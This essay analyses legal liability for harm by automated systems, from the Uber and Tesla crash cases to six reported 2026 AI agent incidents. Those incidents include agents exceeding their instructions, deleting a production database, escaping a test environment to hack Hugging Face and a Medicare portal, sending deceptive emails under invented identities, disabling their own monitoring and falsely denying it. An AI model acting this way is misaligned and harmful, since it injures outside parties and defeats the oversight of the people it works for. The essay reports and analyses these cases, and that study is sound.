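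Vasquez was the only person at Uber who faced criminal charges. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. There, Polk (2019) concluded in a letter that Uber had no criminal liability, but did not explain why. The case then returned to the first county, and in 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

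Vasquez is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have looked up and Uber was paying her to do so. But Uber had far more control over the general risk. It disabled the emergency braking, put one operator in each car instead of two, and decided how closely to check that operators were paying attention. A criminal charge requires more proof than an investigator's finding, and Polk may have thought the evidence against the company fell short. The case still shows how easily people blame the last person who could have prevented a death, even when investigators have found failures throughout the company.

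### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A year later, a crash in Florida led a jury to divide responsibility between a driver and a carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he was supposed to be watching the road. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it, drove through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck two people standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla.

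Judge Beth Bloom set out the evidence before the trial in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Much of it counted against McGee:

- He admitted that he had not been looking. If he had been, he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away.
- He knew that it was his job to notice stop signs.
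- He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. The car displayed a warning that cruise control would not brake.
- It was undisputed that he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds.

Other evidence counted against Tesla:

- The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but gave no audible alert and did not brake.
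- Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert.
- The owner's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and roads with limited access, but Tesla let them switch it on elsewhere.
- In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", penalties for inattentive driving. He often parked briefly, put the car back into drive and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use.

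Tesla had also claimed in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", though there was no evidence that McGee had seen it.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It awarded $129 million in compensatory damages. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), $59 million of this was for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

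McGee's share was about $86.4 million, but he did not have to pay it under this verdict because he was not a defendant, The Express Tribune (2025) reported. He had earlier settled with the family for an undisclosed sum, according to Aletihad's *Tesla ordered by Florida jury to pay $243 million* (2025). Under the European Parliament's 2020 plan for AI operators, victims could have collected the whole $129 million from either party. In Florida, each party generally owes only its own percentage, so the victims bear the loss if one party cannot pay.

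Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was the sole cause and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the case as pending there.

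Business groups support the appeal in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The plaintiffs had said the car was defective because it lacked a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that the extra braking could have made cars stop for hazards that were not there. It warns that makers who add one safety feature will be punished for not adding more. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, or about $128 million.

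Tesla's best argument is about causation, since the plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot. The strikeouts are harder for Tesla to explain, because they show that it had information about this driver's inattention and could have restricted his access to Autopilot. In the terms used for AI agents, McGee had most of the control over the final action and Tesla had much of the control over the general risk. The jurors considered both without a formula and gave no reasons for assigning Tesla 33%, so nobody can tell how much of that share reflected control and how much reflected Tesla's warnings.

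### From cars to agents

Interface would apply several features of the British scheme to AI agents. An agent's request for approval could work like a transition demand, returning responsibility to a user who can step in. Insurers could pay victims first, and developers might have to log agents' actions and give each agent an identifier. Interface acknowledges that cars do a narrower job than agents.

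That difference matters most for authorisation. A regulator can test a car on particular roads against traffic law and the habits of careful drivers. No comparable standard covers everything an office agent might do, so a regulator could more easily authorise agents for narrow jobs, such as paying invoices from approved suppliers.

AI agents can usually allow more time for a handover than cars can. A car at 70 mph cannot wait while its driver works out what is happening, but an agent about to buy a plane ticket can usually wait until the next morning. Its operator could therefore give the supervisor hours instead of seconds to take over. The supervisor may need that time, because reconstructing 200 steps of the agent's work takes longer than assessing the road. A longer transition period only helps if the agent requests help.

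A car also has one driver's seat, a number plate and an insurer. An agent may have several people and companies behind it, and Mukherjee and Chang warn that each can point to the software's autonomy to avoid liability. The victim may not know whose agent it was. A German-style rule for agents would therefore need a register of operators and compulsory insurance. It would also have to cover more kinds of loss, because keeper liability excludes purely financial harm such as a hotel's lost bookings.

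The record in driving favours compensating injured people before settling who controlled the car, as Britain and Germany do. Benavides's family and Angulo, who had to prove Tesla's part in the crash, waited more than six years for a verdict and still face an appeal. The comparison is imperfect, because a German victim may also have to sue over the amount, and Germany caps strict liability far below what the Florida jury awarded.

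The record supports assigning blame and punishment according to control, provided that control includes power over the general risk. The British immunity is fair to a passenger who could not have prevented the car's mistake. But a rule based only on the last five seconds would have put all the responsibility on Vasquez and McGee, and none on the companies that had decided how closely to supervise them.

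## Who had control in recorded AI agent incidents

Investigators and courts spent years on the Tempe and Key Largo crashes, but most public information about harm by AI agents comes from the people and companies involved, often within days of the event. Six incidents from 2026 are documented well enough to ask who set the agent's goal and permissions, who was watching, who could have stopped it, and what its operator knew.

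### A sponsorship in Davos

Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny San Francisco start-up, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. One evening in January he asked an AI agent to arrange it and went to bed. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, the agent spent the night looking up people connected with the event, texting them and negotiating with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship.

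Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. The article mentions no lawsuit over the rest. The main victim was the operator, which is unusual.

Nobody was watching the agent that night, so nobody could have stopped the deal in time. Heyneman might have prevented it the evening before. Andrew Lee, whose company Shortwave makes the agent, recommends letting an agent draft any number of emails but not send any without checking with its user. If the product had a setting to require that check in January, Heyneman had the right to control the negotiation and did not use it. If it didn't, Shortwave had more power to control the negotiation than he did.

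The article says the deal went against Heyneman's original instructions but does not quote them. Yao, who uses the incident as a test case, says the agent went beyond those instructions. Their exact wording would help show whether Heyneman tried to control the spending, for example by writing "do not spend anything", or left it to the agent by never mentioning money.

Yao would check whether the product gave Heyneman a real chance to review a large financial commitment before the agent made it. If it didn't, the companies that built or supplied the agent might be liable. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts, he would share the fault.

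### An attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library that programmers use to draw charts. In February, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small improvement to the code, and Shambaugh closed the request. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

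The agent's operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month and called the project a social experiment. According to The Decoder, the operator wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software on its own. The operator apologised to Shambaugh and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before publication.

The operator had allowed the agent to look for bugs, propose changes, reply to other developers and blog, reportedly with very little prompting. According to a copy of Shambaugh's account on Longterm Wiki, the agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer closed off from the operator's own files. These precautions protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish whatever it wrote.

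The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single developer could see everything the agent was doing. The operator was therefore best placed to notice the attack and stop the agent. Yet the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared, and the operator did not explain why. If the operator knew about the post during those days, the case for blame is much stronger than on the day of publication, because the operator would have had both the information and the power to act, a combination that can make a military commander liable.

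The agent's post attacked Shambaugh's reputation, and press coverage made matters worse. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh complained that the technology site Ars Technica had attributed statements to him that he never made. The site admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes. The post helped cause that article, but the agent's operator had no control over how journalists checked their quotes.

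Shambaugh would have to identify the operator before he could sue.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how a coding agent deleted the company's live database and backups in April. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

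According to an account on Bubbles, the agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when it hit a problem with its login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for an access key that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete live data at Railway, the company that hosted the database. Railway's system did not require confirmation.

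The deletion took nine seconds, so a supervisor watching the screen could have done little to stop it. The decisions that mattered came earlier. PocketOS chose the agent, gave it the job and left the key where the agent could find it. Railway determined what the key could do and kept the backups in the same volume as the data. The makers of Cursor decided when the agent had to ask before acting.

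Freedom of the Press Foundation partly attributes the loss of PocketOS's production database to a decision to give an AI agent access to the live system. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that PocketOS had not realised the key allowed this. Both may be right, since PocketOS could have kept the key from the agent but did not know it needed to.

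PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, which lacked recent reservations and customer sign-ups. Railway later restored the lost data from its own off-site copies, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. The rental companies suffered much of the disruption, although they had not chosen the agent and could not change its settings.

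Crane wrote that the agent had "confessed". The Verge is more cautious, because some of the details come from the agent itself. Railway's access records would be better evidence than the agent's account.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was using a closed environment to test how well its agents could exploit security flaws. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents.

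Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 3,500 a day. The agents reached internal credentials, a database, some stores of source code and five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to its released software, but Dubach points out that this does not prove the agents could not have made any.

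OpenAI had set the goal, built the models and designed the environment. It could have stopped the agents at any point if it had known what they were doing, but it was watching less closely than the victim was. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

OpenAI had also seen signs of trouble. Its technical report describes how agents used an internal software store in May to communicate with one another in unexpected ways. In early July, agents compromised the same store and caused an outage. Staff may not have known at the time that agents had caused it. If they did, continuing to run hacking tests in the same environment looks much more careless than failing to predict a first escape.

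Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI came forward five days later. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint. His view could matter in a criminal case, because American hacking law depends largely on intent.

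On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on a rogue AI agent's attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The FTC is investigating OpenAI, partly over AI escapes of this kind. In August, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found no clear legal answer to that question.

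### A British government test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the operator in another test that July, using models that other organisations had developed. It ran agents through a cyber security challenge 122 times. AISI found that in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions.

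In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to get the code approved. The Record reports that it also sent deceptive emails to real developers. The developer who received the code rejected it, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI set the goal and the permissions. It left internet access on and switched off the filters against misuse, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. Switching off filters is a sensible way to learn what a model can do, but the internet connection exposed people outside the test to risk. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Probably nobody was monitoring the runs live, since iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI is now adding real-time monitoring and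 more precise network controls. AISI has also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

Anthropic had trained the model but did not run the test. It offers Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the safety filters that its generally available model has.

Both organisations published further reports in October 2026. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often called such an attack harmful when the researchers asked it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to what they would do outside tests.

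This result affects how much of the general risk each organisation controlled. If Mythos 5 had simply mistaken a real person for part of the exercise, AISI could have prevented the attack with a clearer instruction. The replay suggests this would not have been enough. AISI could still have cut the internet connection, but only Anthropic could have trained the model differently.

In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In a separate assessment of security incidents involving Claude, Anthropic found that its models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. An operator can reduce the first problem by labelling test environments clearly, but has to rely on permissions or the developer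 to deal with the models' willingness to do harm.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On 19 June, another OpenAI agent was doing a much more ordinary task, researching medical spending. After it failed to get unpublished data from an Australian government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

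OpenAI had set the research task and was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. Its security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, having reviewed billions of test and training runs. So OpenAI had records of what the agent did, but nobody read them in time. In those 54 days, its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public, and staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

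The delay is easier to judge than the break-in because people at OpenAI decided when to warn Australia, whatever a court might conclude about their control over the agent. They knew about the flaw in August and could have reported it that day.

OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage", in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

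Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late warning. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that Albanese ordered a forensic investigation. The government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how Australia's existing criminal and privacy laws might apply to break-ins by AI.

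### Three rules applied to the six incidents

The table shows who would be liable to outsiders under each of three rules: liability follows the right to control the agent, liability requires having directed or approved the harmful act itself, or the operator is strictly liable. The entries are based on analysis of the published accounts, not on court findings.

| Incident | Right to control | Exercised control | Without regard to control |
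|---|---|---|---|
| Davos sponsorship | Heyneman, and perhaps Shortwave | Nobody | Heyneman |
| Attack on Shambaugh | The anonymous operator | Nobody, on the operator's account | The anonymous operator |
| PocketOS | PocketOS, and perhaps Cursor's makers | Nobody | PocketOS |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Nobody, unless setting a hacking task is enough | OpenAI |
| British test | AISI, and perhaps Anthropic | Nobody, unless setting a hacking task is enough | AISI, if anyone suffered a loss |
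| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Nobody | OpenAI |

The right-to-control rule and the strict rule make the same operator responsible in all six cases, because every operator could have narrowed its agent's permissions or declined to run it. The choice of rule therefore affects what a victim has to prove and which other companies she can sue more than it affects whether she can recover any damages.

Suppose a car rental company lost $20,000 of business during the PocketOS outage, and its contract did not say who should pay. Under the strict rule, the company could recover the loss from PocketOS by showing that PocketOS's agent caused it. Under the right-to-control rule, the company would also have to show who could restrict the agent, but it might then have a claim against the makers of Cursor too. Railway controlled the database rather than the agent, so the company would probably need to argue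 that Railway was negligent in letting the key delete live data without confirmation. If liability required exercised control, the company would recover nothing, because nobody told the agent to delete the database.

Making the developer strictly liable instead of the operator would change more of the results. Shortwave would be liable instead of Heyneman, and Anthropic instead of AISI. OpenAI would still be liable for both of its agents' break-ins. In Shambaugh's case, a court would have to decide who had developed the agent that wrote the post, because the operator combined OpenClaw, which anyone can download and modify, with models from several companies.

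The exercised-control results depend on how specific the direction has to be. AISI and OpenAI had told agents to attack computer systems, but not the ones in these incidents. That would probably not be enough under a test like the one applied to the contras in *Nicaragua*. Both organisations could be liable under the looser test from *Tadić*, which counts helping to plan a group's general activity. The Medicare agent had only a research task, so its operator would meet even the looser test only if choosing the agent's purpose and tools counted as planning.

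The table probably makes exercised control look worse than it would in everyday cases. These incidents attracted attention because agents did things nobody had asked for. By contrast, if a landlord tells an agent to send threatening letters to tenants and it does, all three rules make the landlord liable.

Blame would also fall differently from liability. Heyneman made a risky choice, but the risk was mainly to himself. PocketOS did not know what its key could do. OpenAI's blame depends on what its staff understood after the outage in early July, and the anonymous operator's blame depends on when they first read the post. What the operator knew makes no difference under any of the three rules.

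### What counts as an instruction

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). OpenAI thought the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, but had no explanation it found satisfactory.

A rule based on exercised control has to decide whether anyone instructed those agents to do what they did. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to get the overnight tests running again, and it switches off a monitoring program that was slowing them down. A court could read the instruction in at least three ways:

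- **Literally.** The engineer never mentioned the monitor, so she did not tell the agent to switch it off. But people rarely spell out every step, so this reading would excuse operators from most of what their agents do.
- **As the agent took it.** The agent treated the request as permission, so the engineer gave permission. This makes her the author of every misunderstanding, however strange.
- **As a competent colleague would take it.** A colleague would restart the tests but ask before touching a safety monitor. The engineer therefore did not authorise the change.

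The last reading is the fairest to the engineer, but it leaves the victim of a misunderstanding without compensation if liability depends on exercised control. Employment law doesn't have this problem because an employer can be liable for a worker who does the assigned job in a forbidden way. Ferguson, in comparing agents with tools, avoids the problem by assuming that everyone agrees on what the person said.

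Asking the agent would not settle the matter either, because one of the two agents falsely denied weakening the monitoring. A court would need the original instruction and a log that the agent could not alter.

When an agent weakens its own monitoring, its operator exercises less control over it afterwards. If the agent then caused harm that nobody saw, the operator could truthfully say that it had neither directed nor approved the act. The agent's earlier misconduct would therefore help the operator avoid liability under a rule based on exercised control, but not under one based on the right to control, as long as the operator could still have restored the monitoring or shut the agent down.
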